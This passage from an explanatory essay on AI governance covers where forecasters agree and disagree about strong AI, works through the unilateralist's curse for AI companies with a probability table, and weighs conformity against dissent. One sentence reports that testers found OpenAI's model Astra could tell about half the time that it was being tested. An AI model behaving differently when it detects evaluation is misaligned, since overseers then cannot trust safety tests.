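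The essay lists eleven points of agreement. All five wanted independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They thought AI shouldn't control critical systems such as nuclear weapons, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. They also thought nobody had solved alignment, the problem of training AI to behave as people intend, so developers shouldn't rely on it as their only defence.

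They disagreed mainly about "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything that top humans can, but faster and more cheaply. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median arrival dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. They thought slow feedback from the real world would limit progress, while the others expected progress to accelerate once AI automated AI research. Narayanan still held his basic view in 2026, when he told Mounk in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* that AI's effects would take decades.

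The camps also disagreed about safety. Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in other ways of controlling AI systems, but the AI 2027 group expected these methods to fail as AI became increasingly superhuman.

The essay grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025. Some participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. This fits the 2023 study, in which events before 2030 were poor cruxes. It also suggests that opponents can agree on precautions for the next few years without settling their disagreement about what happens later.

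Their shared forecasts may still be wrong. All five expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. By October 2026 that looked doubtful. Anthropic said that month, according to Business Standard, that one of its models had designed quantum circuits without human input between attempts, and that some were far better than published ones. An automated evaluator scored the designs, so the model was independent only in a limited sense.

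The essay didn't say whether to slow AI down. Lifland and Narayanan agreed on audits and transparency, but a year later they still disagreed about speed. Lifland wanted a pause, while Narayanan wanted to regulate only a particular form of self-improvement.

### When the most optimistic actor decides

Even people who all want what is best for humanity can cause a disaster if each can act alone. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* gives the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who released European rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many others could have done the same, and only one person had to misjudge the risk for it to happen.

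Suppose several AI companies can each start a self-improving system that would do more harm than good. Each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it beneficial, and their errors are independent. With N companies, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9^N. The table compares this with the chance under a rule that nobody may proceed unless a majority agrees.

| Companies | Any one can go ahead | A majority must approve |
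|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 3% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% |
| 9 | 61% | 0.09% |

The same arithmetic applies to a beneficial agreement that needs everyone's consent. If five companies must all join a slowdown, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking the slowdown is harmful, there is a 41% chance that at least one will block it. Giving every company a veto over new systems would therefore stop too many good ones.

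As with Condorcet's voters, a majority helps only if errors are at least partly independent, but all five companies might rely on the same faulty safety test. Rodriguez reports that testers found OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, so such a shared failure is plausible.

Real companies also compete. Rodriguez says that OpenAI's safety framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. One optimistic company could therefore make others less careful, an effect the simple calculation leaves out.

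### Conformity and the value of dissent

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* proposes that people in this situation become less willing to act alone, enough to remove the group's bias towards action. They can do this without talking to each other if each person, before going ahead, asks what it would mean if everyone else had decided against it. In the paper's model, estimates are typically off by one unit, and most projects' true values lie within about one unit of zero. If only one person could act, she should proceed if she estimates the value above zero. If two people could act, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and if four could, at least 1.

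They can also hold a majority vote and accept the outcome, which the paper summarises as "comply in action, defy in thought". But the choice of voters can bias the result. People who thought frontier AI was too dangerous to build may never have started a company, so a vote among frontier companies would leave them out. It would also exclude almost everyone who would bear the risk.

The strongest reason to resist conformity is that lone dissenters have sometimes done a great deal of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most people with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret, so a vote among them would probably have stopped him. The paper argues that people may remember successful rebels better than harmful ones, and that a wider group of voters might have supported the leak. Both points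 are reasonable, but Ellsberg couldn't have asked the public without revealing what he knew.

Conformity makes the most sense for actions that impose a serious and irreversible risk on others. It is not a reason to stop a panel member from publishing a minority forecast, or a scientist from pursuing an unpopular theory on paper. It also leaves a company free to slow down alone, since its rivals can still continue.

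Disclosure is harder to judge because it is both speech and action. An employee who reveals that a company ignored a failed safety test helps the public judge the company. One who publishes instructions for making a dangerous virus puts everyone at risk. When a disclosure might both inform the public and endanger it, the employee could take the evidence to the panel's cleared reviewers. If those reviewers also served the company's interests, she would have to choose, as Ellsberg did, between keeping the evidence secret and leaking it.
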